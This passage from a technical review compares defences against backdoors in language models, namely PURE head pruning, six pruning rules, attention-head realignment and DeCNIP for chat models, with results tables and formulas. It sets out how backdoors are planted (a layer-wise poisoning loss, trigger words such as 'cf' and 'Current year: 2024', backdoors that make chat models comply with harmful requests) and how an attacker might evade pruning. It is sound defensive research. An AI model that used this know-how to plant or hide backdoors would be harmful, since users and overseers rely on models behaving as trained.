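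The user always fine-tuned on SST-2. The attacker either had SST-2 as well or had to poison the model with another dataset, which was either IMDB or Yelp's restaurant and shop reviews. The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, and maximum-entropy fine-tuning, which first trains the model to be unsure of every label and then fine-tunes it normally. The table gives the LFR on BERT in per cent, averaged over five runs.

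| Attack | Attacker's data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | Maximum entropy | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 83.18 | 38.46 | 20.14 | 9.53 |
| BadNets | Yelp | 98.97 | 73.64 | 29.63 | 9.53 |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 100.00 | 99.06 | 86.36 | 14.63 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 97.38 | 54.20 | 23.22 | 11.92 |
| RIPPLe | Yelp | 100.00 | 82.90 | 71.96 | 11.63 |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 99.95 | 74.48 | 85.33 | 10.47 |
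| Layer-wise | IMDB | 98.27 | 85.96 | 88.46 | 14.57 |
| Layer-wise | Yelp | 99.77 | 97.24 | 99.86 | 16.87 |
| Layer-wise | SST-2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 71.07 |

An unpoisoned BERT had an LFR of 8.27% on sentences with these rare words, so 9.53% is about as low as any defence could get. PURE came within a few points of that level in five of the six BadNets and RIPPLe cases and was about six points above it in the other. Clean accuracy was usually about one point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and up to three points lower under layer-wise poisoning. The whole procedure took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, roughly 34 minutes instead of 17 on one graphics card.

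Attacks were harder to remove when the attacker had the user's own dataset. One likely reason is that a model already trained on SST-2 has little to learn from it, so fine-tuning on the same sentences produces small gradients and barely changes the weights. That gives PURE an advantage over the alternatives in the table, because it deletes weights regardless of gradient size.

PURE's results varied more on the other models. On DistilBERT, it reduced the LFR of the BadNets and RIPPLe attacks to 12–19%. On RoBERTa, it reduced the LFR to 8–14%, but fine-tuning with a higher learning rate sometimes did nearly as well. For layer-wise poisoning from IMDB on RoBERTa, the LFR was already down to 18.13% after ordinary fine-tuning, and it was 18.73% with PURE. The paper reports a statistically significant lead over the second-best defence for BERT and DistilBERT, but not for RoBERTa.

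### Why layer-wise poisoning is harder

With the user's dataset in the attacker's hands, layer-wise poisoning still had an LFR of 71.07% on BERT after PURE, 57.80% on RoBERTa and 76.21% on DistilBERT. Ordinary poisoning calculates its loss from the last layer's output and so mostly changes the upper layers, where fine-tuning can undo it. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* instead takes the CLS vector after every layer and feeds each one to the same classifier $F$. With $h_i$ for the vector after layer $i$ on a clean text, $\hat h_i$ for the vector when the text contains the trigger, $y$ for the correct label and $y_T$ for the target label, the attacker minimises

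$$\sum_i\Big[L\big(F(h_i),\,y\big)+L\big(F(\hat h_i),\,y_T\big)\Big].$$

Layer-wise poisoning pushes even the first layers to put the target label into the CLS vector when a trigger is present. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on clean data and tested each layer separately, the backdoor had weakened only in the top few layers. At a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning cut the LFR of BadNets to 12.0% and that of RIPPLe to 18.0%, but left that of layer-wise poisoning at 56.5%. An unpoisoned model scored 8.9% in the same test.

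The design also suggests why pruning heads is less effective here. Once an early layer has put the target label into the CLS vector, skip connections can carry it to the later layers, so no head in the last layers has to attend to the trigger. The defender would need to find the responsible heads in the early layers, whereas Lyu and colleagues found the drifting heads of ordinary backdoors mostly in the later layers. This can't be the full explanation, since PURE did well when the attacker had poisoned the layers with IMDB or Yelp.

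Zhao and colleagues tested PURE against this attack only with single-word triggers. The original attack can also require two words together, such as "cf" and "bb", so that a search through the vocabulary finds nothing.

### What pruning contributes

The most informative experiment tests each half of PURE separately. "Pruning only" removes the heads and then fine-tunes without the penalty. "Penalty only" keeps every head and fine-tunes with the penalty. The table gives LFR on BERT in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

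| Attack | Attacker's data | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 34.91 ± 35.01 | 9.72 ± 1.74 | 9.53 ± 0.87 |
| BadNets | Yelp | 52.94 ± 41.89 | 10.33 ± 0.63 | 9.53 ± 0.44 |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 46.45 ± 26.23 | 14.25 ± 0.64 | 14.63 ± 1.55 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 57.48 ± 22.26 | 11.36 ± 0.43 | 11.92 ± 0.57 |
| RIPPLe | Yelp | 15.51 ± 7.04 | 11.16 ± 0.76 | 11.63 ± 1.52 |
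| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 25.70 ± 9.34 | 11.35 ± 0.36 | 10.47 ± 1.15 |
| Layer-wise | IMDB | 21.07 ± 18.83 | 83.55 ± 5.33 | 14.57 ± 3.13 |
| Layer-wise | Yelp | 61.82 ± 19.72 | 53.51 ± 13.72 | 16.87 ± 2.23 |
| Layer-wise | SST-2 | 97.76 ± 2.50 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 71.07 ± 3.32 |

Against BadNets and RIPPLe, using the penalty alone, without pruning any heads, works as well as the full method. The two methods' averages are never more than one point apart, and the penalty alone is slightly better in three of the six cases.

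Pruning alone is unreliable as well as weaker. In the first row, the standard deviation is as large as the average. Hypothetical results of 9%, 9%, 9%, 50% and 97% would give almost exactly that average and standard deviation, so pruning may have removed the backdoor completely in some runs and hardly affected it in others. The average is little reassurance to a user who will run the defence once, on one model, and has no trigger to test the result with.

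The penalty works even without pruning, although it should barely affect idle heads. These backdoors may depend more on busy heads, like the eleventh head in the pilot, than the dormancy idea suggests. The penalty also changes the layers below an idle head, and therefore the vectors that the head receives, which could also explain this. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

Pruning was most useful against layer-wise poisoning. With IMDB as the attacker's data, the penalty alone left an LFR of 83.55%, and adding pruning reduced it to 14.57%. With Yelp, pruning and the penalty each left an LFR above 50% when used alone, but together they left 16.87%. The penalty alone also lowered clean accuracy to between 86% and 87%, while PURE, which adds pruning, kept it between 89% and 91%. Zhao and colleagues explain that low-variance heads, if left in place, increase $\lambda_l$ and make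 the penalty so strong that the other heads can't focus on the words that matter.

### Why syntax and style triggers leave about 30%

PURE looks much weaker against the other kinds of trigger. The LFR after PURE was 34.53% for syntax and 29.53% for Bible style, slightly higher than the 33.35% and 28.22% achieved by raising the learning rate. Pruning alone worked better against these triggers than the penalty alone, leaving an LFR of 35.56% for syntax and 27.43% for style, compared with 40.05% and 34.02%.

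Most of the remaining misclassifications do not come from the backdoor. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on an unpoisoned BERT, and it also classified many of the rewritten negative sentences as positive.

| LFR on BERT (%) | Rare words | Syntax | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned, ordinary fine-tuning | 8.27 | 25.47 | 17.80 |
| Never poisoned, PURE | 10.28 | 30.28 | 23.22 |
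| Poisoned, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.18 to 100 | 41.73 | 35.37 |
| Poisoned, PURE | 9.53 to 71.07 | 34.53 | 29.53 |

For syntax, the backdoor accounts for about 16 points of the 41.73% that remains after ordinary fine-tuning, and PURE reduces this excess to about 9 points. For style, it reduces the excess from about 18 points to 12. PURE therefore removes between a third and a half of the excess, a modest result but better than it appears from the raw figures.

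PURE also seems to make a model worse at reading unusual sentences, which clean accuracy alone would not show. In the table, applying PURE to a model with no backdoor raised the LFR on rewritten sentences by about five points, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by only 1.2 points. The undefended clean model is still the fairer baseline, because the user would presumably like a model that works as well as that one. Measured against the defended clean model, the excess after PURE is smaller, at four points for syntax and six for style.

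Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, had already measured this floor. Their clean BERT gave the target label to 25.46% of SST-2 sentences rewritten with the syntax trigger, almost the same as the later figure. They attribute this to rewriting that changed some sentences' meanings and to text too unlike the training data for the model to classify reliably. They propose subtracting the clean model's attack success rate from the backdoored model's, the calculation used for the excess figures above.

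The floor for style triggers is uncertain. Shen and colleagues report that a clean BERT gave the target label for 79.98% of SST-2 sentences rewritten in Bible style, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 17.80%. The two teams may have rewritten the sentences differently or counted different ones, but a gap of 62 percentage points is too large to treat either figure as settled.

The floor for syntax can be low. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the clean BERT of Shen and colleagues gave the target label for only 6.02% of the rewritten texts. Rewriting presumably garbles the sentiment of a short review more easily than the topic of a news story. A test on AG News should therefore show more clearly whether PURE removes a syntax backdoor.

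*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor* contains such a test, run by a different team. On AG News, PURE reduced the success rate of the syntax attack on BERT from 95.01% to 33.65%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 29.03%. The two teams' set-ups may differ, but a floor of about 6% can't explain a success rate of 33.65%, so much of the backdoor evidently survived. On SST-2, the success rates after PURE were 35.26% for the syntax attack and 16.98% for BadNets, both close to the original results.

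That team argues that a syntax or style trigger has no single word for attention to concentrate on. The signal is spread over the sentence, so heads that detect it may not show the sharp change from even to concentrated attention that PURE relies on. Both explanations can be right. On SST-2, the rewriting causes most of the remaining errors, while on AG News the defence seems to miss much of the backdoor.

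The same retest applied PURE to a classifier built on Llama 2, a much larger model, and BadNets still succeeded 33.45% of the time on film reviews. Llama 2 reads text from left to right and has no CLS token like BERT's, so it lacks the position that PURE's score was built around. Chat models are even further from the setting PURE was designed for. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that a backdoor in a chat model affects a whole generated answer and not just one label.

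Zhao and colleagues also did not test PURE against an attack that deliberately places the backdoor in heads with high variance on clean text, which the method would keep. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes an added training loss that could be used for such an attack, because it makes selected heads concentrate on the trigger. It was meant to strengthen attacks at low poisoning rates, but an attacker could presumably select heads that the user's task depends on. The penalty would then have to counter the backdoor without help from pruning. The penalty alone worked against BadNets and RIPPLe, but neither attack was designed to evade it.

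Low variance is only one possible sign of a suspicious head. Chapagain and colleagues kept the 85% threshold and compared other ways of ranking heads on the syntax and style attacks. Their figures for PURE and for ordinary fine-tuning match those of Zhao and colleagues to two decimal places, so the 41.73% in both papers probably comes from a single measurement.

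## Six rules for choosing which heads to prune, and an alternative that repairs them

Chapagain and colleagues left out PURE's penalty on concentrated attention and tested six ways of choosing which heads to prune as a defence against the syntax and style triggers.

### The six rules

Most of the rules run inside PURE's loop, with two changes. The defender removes the least important heads in batches instead of one by one, and backtracks when a batch lowers clean accuracy below the threshold. For example, if each batch contains six heads and the seventh batch lowers accuracy from 86% to 83%, below the threshold of 85%, the defender restores the most important heads in that batch and stops.

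Gradient-based pruning scores head $h$ of layer $l$ by

$$I_h^l=\sum_{\text{batches}}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^l_{h,\mathrm{key}}}\right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean data, and $W_{h,\mathrm{key}}^l$ is one of the two weight matrices the head uses to compute its attention. A low score means small changes in where the head attends would hardly affect the model's predictions on clean data, so the defender removes low-scoring heads first.

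This can pick out quite different heads from PURE's variance score. A head first gives each token $j$ a raw score $s_j$ and then converts the scores into weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. With $g_j$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $a_j$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_k g_k\Big).$$

If one token gets all the weight, this is zero for every token, because the bracket is zero for that token and $a_j$ is zero for the others. The key matrix affects the loss only through the raw scores, so a head that always behaves like this has a gradient of zero, and the gradient rule removes it first. Its variance is the highest possible, so PURE would remove it last. The difference could matter for backdoors, because Lyu and colleagues found that heads which normally focus on a full stop or a special token often switch to the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues don't report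 which heads each rule removed, so we don't know whether this happened in their models.

A second rule combines the gradient score with L1 and L2 penalties, which grow with the absolute and squared sizes of the weights and so favour fewer and smaller weights. Layer-wise pruning uses variance again but removes a set share of the heads in each layer, from 20% in early layers to 80% in the deepest, because it assumes that backdoors are mostly in the deeper layers. Another rule removes heads at random several times and uses the resulting models as an ensemble. Bayesian pruning runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout, to estimate each head's uncertainty. It then removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty.

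In the reinforcement-learning rule, the agent removes a random head with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise removes the head with the lowest precomputed variance score. The formula does not change as the agent gains experience. When $\varepsilon=0$, the rule gives the same pruning order as PURE.

### What the rules achieved

All results are for BERT on SST-2, with an attacker who has the user's dataset. The table gives the label flip rate (LFR) and clean accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. The row for PURE without its penalty comes from Zhao and colleagues, and the others come from Chapagain and colleagues.

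| Method | Syntax: LFR | Syntax: accuracy | Style: LFR | Style: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.73 ± 3.97 | 91.94 ± 0.31 | 35.37 ± 2.05 | 92.26 ± 0.37 |
| Higher learning rate | 33.35 ± 3.86 | 91.53 ± 0.29 | 28.22 ± 3.82 | 91.29 ± 0.12 |
| Maximum entropy | 49.16 ± 3.10 | 91.42 ± 0.43 | 29.77 ± 5.59 | 91.69 ± 0.19 |
| PURE | 34.53 ± 0.91 | 91.55 ± 0.33 | 29.53 ± 2.16 | 91.67 ± 0.31 |
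| PURE, pruning only | 35.56 ± 0.67 | 91.57 ± 0.33 | 27.43 ± 2.41 | 91.62 ± 0.64 |
| Gradient | 31.71 ± 0.85 | 91.61 ± 0.52 | 30.29 ± 1.36 | 91.32 ± 0.53 |
| Gradient with L1/L2 | 33.62 ± 1.90 | 92.69 ± 2.14 | 31.56 ± 2.85 | 90.96 ± 1.13 |
| Layer-wise variance | 37.35 ± 0.78 | 92.55 ± 0.19 | 33.01 ± 2.39 | 92.53 ± 0.43 |
| Random ensemble | 37.54 ± 2.50 | 92.42 ± 0.43 | 32.31 ± 4.34 | 92.60 ± 0.49 |
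| Reinforcement learning | 35.54 ± 1.99 | 92.70 ± 0.37 | 28.11 ± 1.52 | 92.83 ± 0.23 |
| Bayesian | 37.37 ± 1.37 | 92.61 ± 0.24 | 29.52 ± 1.25 | 92.59 ± 0.41 |

Gradient pruning did best against the syntax trigger, cutting the LFR by ten points, to within about six points of a never-poisoned BERT's. But a higher learning rate without pruning came within 1.6 points of gradient pruning's result, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the higher learning rate's results (3.86).

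Against the style trigger, the best of the six rules and the higher learning rate performed almost equally, reaching 28.11% and 28.22%. If about half of the 872 sentences in Zhao and colleagues' test set are negative, that difference of 0.11 percentage points is equivalent to about half a sentence.

Reinforcement learning, the best of the six rules against the style trigger, nearly reproduces PURE's pruning. It scored 35.54% and 28.11%, while PURE's pruning-only variant had scored 35.56% and 27.43% a year earlier. One would expect scores this close from the same ranking with some random choices mixed in. The six-rule comparison therefore did not improve on the best published pruning result for the style trigger.

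### Do different triggers need different rules?

Chapagain and colleagues conclude that gradient pruning works best against syntax triggers, while reinforcement learning and Bayesian pruning work better against style triggers. The evidence for Bayesian pruning is very weak. It beat gradient pruning on style by 0.77 points, which is less than either method's standard deviation, and it did no better on syntax than removing heads at random.

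The differences between gradient pruning and reinforcement learning are harder to dismiss, with gradient pruning 3.8 points better on syntax and 2.2 points worse on style. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind each average. If it was five, as in the PURE experiments, each difference has a standard error of about one point. The syntax result would then be unlikely to be due to chance, and the style result would be borderline. Repeated runs on one dataset and one type of BERT still can't establish a general rule about kinds of trigger. The ranking might differ on news articles or with another syntactic pattern.

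The comparison with the older defences has a separate problem, because they may have been tested on different sentences from the six rules. All the baseline averages, not just those for PURE and ordinary fine-tuning, are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues, and all but one of the standard deviations match too (the exception, for the higher learning rate on syntax, is 3.86 where the PURE paper has 1.86). Copying baselines is common and harmless if the tests are the same. But Zhao and colleagues used 6,730 examples for validation and 872 for testing, and Chapagain and colleagues describe the reverse. If that description is right, the different test sentences could explain why four of the six rules give higher clean accuracy than the unpruned model on both triggers. Comparisons among the six rules would still be fair.

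Chapagain and colleagues also plot the CLS vectors of clean test sentences before and after gradient pruning. They take the shift in the clusters as a sign that the backdoor's representations are gone, but I don't think the plot can support that.

The sentences contain no trigger, and any round of pruning and fine-tuning would change the vectors. The experiments also leave out rare-word triggers and layer-wise poisoning, the attack against which pruning had helped PURE most.

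### Heads that start to look alike

PURE and most of the six rules select heads that seem unnecessary on clean text. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Haotian Jin and colleagues examine how heads respond to a trigger, and they retrain the suspicious ones instead of deleting them.

Jin and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama 2 and recorded, as a list of numbers for each head, how strongly each generated token attended to each prompt token. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 when two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions. On clean text, the most similar 1% of head pairs had similarities above 0.915, 0.885 and 0.930 for the three backdoors. On text with triggers, those cut-offs rose to 0.992, 0.972 and 0.995. They suggest that many heads attend only to the trigger because it alone determines the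 answer.

The effect also appeared with the syntax trigger, which has no single trigger word. However, all the published figures come from backdoored models. An odd word or unusual sentence structure might also make heads more similar in a clean model, and a defender would need to know how often that happens before treating similarity as a sign of a backdoor.

Each head then gets a safety score,

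$$S=1-\big[\alpha\,c+(1-\alpha)\,r\big],$$

where $c$ is its highest similarity to any other head and $r$ is its influence on the loss, relative to the most influential head. The influence measure multiplies the head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. With the chosen setting of $\alpha=0.7$, a head with $c=0.98$ and $r=0.4$ scores 0.19. Anything below 0.3 counts as suspicious and anything above 0.7 as safe, so a head with $c=0.35$ and $r=0.1$, which scores 0.73, is safe.

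This method treats a large gradient as a reason to repair a head, whereas gradient pruning treats it as a reason to keep the head. They differ because pruning has to be limited to heads the model can do without, while repair can also target heads the model relies on that contribute to the backdoor.

The repair has two stages. Jin and colleagues average the attention patterns of the safe heads, $\bar A_{\mathrm{safe}}$, and train the suspicious heads to imitate that average by minimising

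$$\sum_{h\ \mathrm{suspicious}}\big\lVert A_h(x)-\bar A_{\mathrm{safe}}(x)\big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

which adds up the squared differences between the two attention patterns on input $x$. The safe heads stay fixed in this stage. Fine-tuning on a small number of clean examples follows, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for safe heads and 0.000005 for suspicious ones, so that the model recovers its accuracy mainly through heads that the backdoor didn't use.

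Under the procedure, a defender who isn't satisfied scores the heads again and repeats the repair. The score seems a poor guide at that point, because perfectly aligned heads would all have the same attention pattern, and the score marks heads with the same pattern as suspicious.

The method also needs a triggered input to turn up, although its users don't have to know the trigger. In the deployment that Jin and colleagues describe, the system processes inputs in batches, checks for abnormal similarity and uses the input that raised the alarm to find the suspicious heads. PURE and the six rules don't need such an input, so they can be used before anyone has attacked.

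### Repair against removal

Jin and colleagues compared realignment with fine-pruning, PURE and maximum-entropy fine-tuning on BERT and on Llama 2, which they prompted to choose a label. The five attacks used a rare word, the syntax pattern, exclamatory sentences, synonym swaps and rewriting by ChatGPT, and each put triggers in 20% of the training examples. The table shows attack success in per cent, averaged over the five attacks.

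| Model and task | No defence | Fine-pruning | PURE | Maximum entropy | Realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 94.2 | 32.9 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 16.9 |
| BERT, news topics | 95.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2, film reviews | 86.2 | 43.2 | 35.4 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2, news topics | 79.6 | 46.8 | 41.5 | 25.8 | 25.9 |

Realignment beat both pruning methods in all twenty combinations of model, task and attack, and it never lowered clean accuracy by more than about three points. Its lead was especially large against the syntax attack. On film reviews with BERT, it cut that attack's success to 15.66%, compared with 35.26% for PURE. Both methods were presumably tested on the same rewritten sentences, so garbled meaning can't explain most of the attack success that remained after PURE in this test, although it seemed to in the original one. The attacker's target label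 here was "negative" rather than "positive", which may change how often rewriting alone flips a label.

Maximum-entropy fine-tuning's results are harder to account for, because it singles out no heads. It matched realignment on news topics and did better in five of the twenty combinations. However, its results depend heavily on the set-up. Against BadNets on SST-2, it left an attack success rate of 15.23% here but an LFR of 86.36% in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. The two teams used different target labels, poisoning rates and training sets, so figures from the two papers can't be compared.

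Separate tests of the two stages show that alignment provides most of the protection against the backdoor. On film reviews with BERT, averaged over the five attacks, fine-tuning alone left attack success at 60.5%. Alignment alone cut it to 20.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.2%. Using both stages brought attack success to 16.9% and clean accuracy to 89.7%.

The evidence doesn't include a test of finding heads by similarity and then deleting them. Realignment differs from PURE in how it picks heads, in what it does to them and probably in using a triggered input, and any of these differences could explain its better results. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent reason to prefer repair. It studied triggers that make a model switch language, and the overlap it reports between the top ten trigger heads and the top ten heads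 for output language works out at three to six shared heads. Deleting those would presumably also damage the model's ordinary use of language.

Jin and colleagues also tuned their settings by measuring attack success, which a defender who doesn't know any triggers couldn't do. They found it was lowest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Their appendix shows that it also falls as the threshold for suspicion rises, though for most attacks raising the threshold above 0.3 helps little.

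### Generated text

Jin and colleagues did not test fine-pruning or PURE on open-ended answers, so their experiments provide no evidence that repair beats pruning in a chat model. They instead compared their method with CleanGen, which needs a clean reference model; MuScleLoRA, which restricts how the model trains; and GraCeFul, which filters out poisoned samples. They used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and the triggers were a phrase about OpenAI, the line "Current year: 2024" and a combination that included both.

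When the backdoor made the model refuse requests, realignment had the lowest attack success in all six cases, between 8.5% and 15.4%. When it made the model's answers slant positive or negative, GraCeFul had lower attack success than realignment in five of six cases, with an average of 14.4% against realignment's 21.5%. Jin and colleagues think refusal is a narrow behaviour that attention-based repair can suppress precisely, while a slant affects word choice throughout an answer and leaves no concentrated abnormality in the attention. The paper defines attack success only as a classification accuracy, so it is unclear what counted as a slanted answer.

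The year trigger comes from the sleeper-agent experiments. Realignment cut its success rate to between 8.5% and 25.7%, but the models tested were small and had learned to refuse or to slant their answers. This does not show that realignment would remove the backdoor from the original models, which wrote insecure code.

PURE and realignment both depend on the trigger changing attention in a recognisable way. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the input's length as a trigger instead of its words. There appears to be no published test of head pruning against such triggers.

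## DeCNIP: weakening backdoor neurons in chat models

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. If $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of an answer to prompt $x$, the probability of that answer is

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A backdoor in a classifier changes one decision, and a defence works if it changes that decision back. In a chat model, the trigger can affect every factor in this product directly. It can also affect later words through earlier ones, because an answer that opens by agreeing to a harmful request will probably continue in the same way. The defender has no single correct output to restore, and has to preserve many abilities, from writing code to refusing dangerous requests.

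Small amounts of damage also add up over a long answer. Suppose an edit gives the model a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each token. A 300-token answer then goes wrong somewhere with probability $1-0.995^{300}$, or about 78%. A classifier with the same fault would make one extra mistake in every 200 texts.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) describe a further danger. They knew the trigger and measured the change in activations it caused. This change overlapped with the activations behind the model's refusals, and when they removed it, the model gave more harmful answers.

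### A substitute for the trigger

Li and colleagues designed DeCNIP (Defense with Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning) for chat models in 2026. It targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger. DeCNIP finds a string that has the same effect as a trigger, compares the model's activations with and without that string, and weakens the neurons that respond to it.

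The search is based on how triggers change a model's activations. Li and colleagues recorded Llama 2's activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a planted trigger. In the first layer, the trigger made little difference to the activations on harmful requests. In the middle layers, it moved them towards the activations on harmless requests, and near the end they were more like those than like the activations on harmful requests without the trigger. The trigger apparently stops the model from treating the request as dangerous.

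DeCNIP looks for a short string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its usual output on harmless ones. It starts from a neutral string, uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and keeps those that bring the outputs closer together. If the resulting string makes the model comply with enough harmful requests, DeCNIP adds it to a list of substitute triggers.

The experiments gave the defender some help. They defined "enough" as 90% of the planted trigger's success rate, which a real defender couldn't know. The search also used 50 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the same set of 100 requests the attacker had used to plant at least two of the backdoors.

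### Choosing the neurons

Many recent chat models, including the ones in these experiments, have feed-forward neurons with a gate. Neuron $i$ adds

$$v_i\;\sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

to the layer's output, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two sets of incoming weights, $v_i$ holds the outgoing weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. DeCNIP examines the three corresponding weight matrices separately and treats each unit of a matrix's output as a neuron.

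For each one, the defender calculates $A_{\mathrm{trig}}$, its mean activation on harmful requests with the substitute triggers. The comparison value, $A_{\mathrm{norm}}$, is halfway between its mean activation on harmless requests and its mean activation on harmful requests without a trigger. DeCNIP selects the neuron if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Both values are positive, $A_{\mathrm{trig}}-A_{\mathrm{norm}}>\eta$, and $(A_{\mathrm{trig}}-A_{\mathrm{norm}})/A_{\mathrm{norm}}>\lambda$.
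2. The two values have opposite signs and $|A_{\mathrm{trig}}-A_{\mathrm{norm}}|>\eta$.

For the gate matrix, only the first condition applies. With the thresholds for Llama 2, $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, some made-up neurons come out as follows:

| $A_{\mathrm{norm}}$ | $A_{\mathrm{trig}}$ | Change | Relative change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | +1.2 | +150% | selected under condition 1 |
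| −0.3 | 0.9 | +1.2 | not used | selected under condition 2 |
| 6.0 | 7.2 | +1.2 | +20% | not selected: relative change too small |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | +800% | not selected: change too small |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −75% | not selected: activation falls |

A neuron that helps to produce refusals might behave like the one in the last row, with its activation dropping when the trigger appears. DeCNIP doesn't change such a neuron, which makes sense because weakening it further wouldn't restore the refusal.

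Because of how it calculates $A_{\mathrm{norm}}$, DeCNIP can select neurons that the model needs for ordinary answers. Suppose a neuron's mean activation is 2.0 on harmless requests and 0 on harmful ones, so that $A_{\mathrm{norm}}$ is 1.0. If a trigger makes the model process harmful requests as harmless, the neuron's mean activation on those requests might rise to 2.1. The neuron then meets the first condition, even though this is close to its usual activation on harmless requests.

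The last step multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a damping factor, $\alpha$. Li and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each model to keep the share of selected neurons reasonable, and this share averaged about 0.1%.

### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, using four backdoor attacks that make the model comply with harmful requests. VPI trains the model on examples containing the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", and a version of the sleeper-agent attack does the same with "Current year: 2024". BadEdit and JailbreakEdit change the weights directly and use the triggers "BadMagic" and "cf" respectively.

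The test set had 712 harmful requests that DeCNIP had not used. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier labelled the answer unsafe and a second labelled it as following the request, which should prevent gibberish from counting. To measure side effects, the researchers used HumanEval, a coding test, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over the twenty combinations of model and attack.

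| Defence | Attack success (%) | HumanEval (% solved) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.18 | 52.3 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary pruning | 29.86 | 26.8 | 6.0 |
| PURE | 31.83 | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| Gradient pruning | 31.09 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22.61 | 31.8 | 6.7 |
| DeCNIP | 2.90 | 50.8 | 7.3 |

Ordinary pruning here is a method for making models smaller. Gradient pruning did best against syntax triggers in the comparison by Chapagain and colleagues. Three defences that did not involve pruning left attack success between 37.91% and 52.27%.

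DeCNIP leads by a very large margin. On a third test of usefulness, a set of everyday instructions, the average score fell only from 69.5% to 69.3%. On Llama 2 70B, ten times the size of the smallest model, DeCNIP cut average attack success from 56.53% to 7.33%.

PURE and gradient pruning, which were designed for BERT, left the attacks about half as successful and damaged the models so badly that they solved few coding problems. This isn't entirely a fair test of PURE, because Li and colleagues do not explain what they used in place of BERT's CLS token.

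The 2.90% figure is the attack success rate with the substitute triggers. With the planted triggers, which are the ones a user would want protection from, the rate was slightly lower, at 2.52%. The detailed results in the appendix don't quite match the main table. For Qwen3, for example, the average is 0.01% in the main table and 2.08% in the appendix. Recalculating the overall average from the detailed results gives about 3.4% instead of 2.90%, which doesn't affect the ranking.

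Safety fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of safe answers, was more competitive with DeCNIP than its average suggests. It left attack success above 50% on the two Llama models but reduced it to 2.05% on Gemma 2, 1.22% on Qwen2.5 and 3.06% on Qwen3. The Gemma 2 result is better than DeCNIP's 4.43%, but DeCNIP's figure comes from tests with the substitute triggers, while the other defences seem to have been tested with the planted ones. With the planted triggers, DeCNIP reduced attack success on Gemma 2 to 0.27%.

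On Qwen2.5, fine-tuning instead did slightly better than DeCNIP against the planted triggers, with 1.22% against 1.46%. But it also cut the model's score on HumanEval, a test of coding ability, from 74.76% to 0.43%. Qwen3's score fell much less after fine-tuning, from 80.8% to 73.2%. For Gemma 2 and Qwen3, then, a defender could get most of DeCNIP's benefit from ordinary safety training, without searching for triggers or neurons.

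### Damping against deletion

Despite its name, DeCNIP weakens the selected neurons instead of pruning them. Setting $\alpha$ to zero would delete them, and Li and colleagues tried this on three models with the VPI backdoor. Each cell in the table gives attack success and then the HumanEval score, both in per cent.

| Damping factor $\alpha$ | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | 0.14 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.85 | 4.17 / 1.59 |
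| 0.01 | 0.27 / 4.51 | 2.36 / 1.34 | 4.72 / 12.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 / 47.92 | 4.72 / 79.34 | 4.75 / 57.36 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 / 48.52 | 41.67 / 79.51 | 8.61 / 59.05 |
| 0.5 | 15.28 / 48.76 | 68.47 / 80.24 | 15.00 / 59.17 |
| 1 (no change) | 86.53 / 48.90 | 78.47 / 80.98 | 26.53 / 60.37 |

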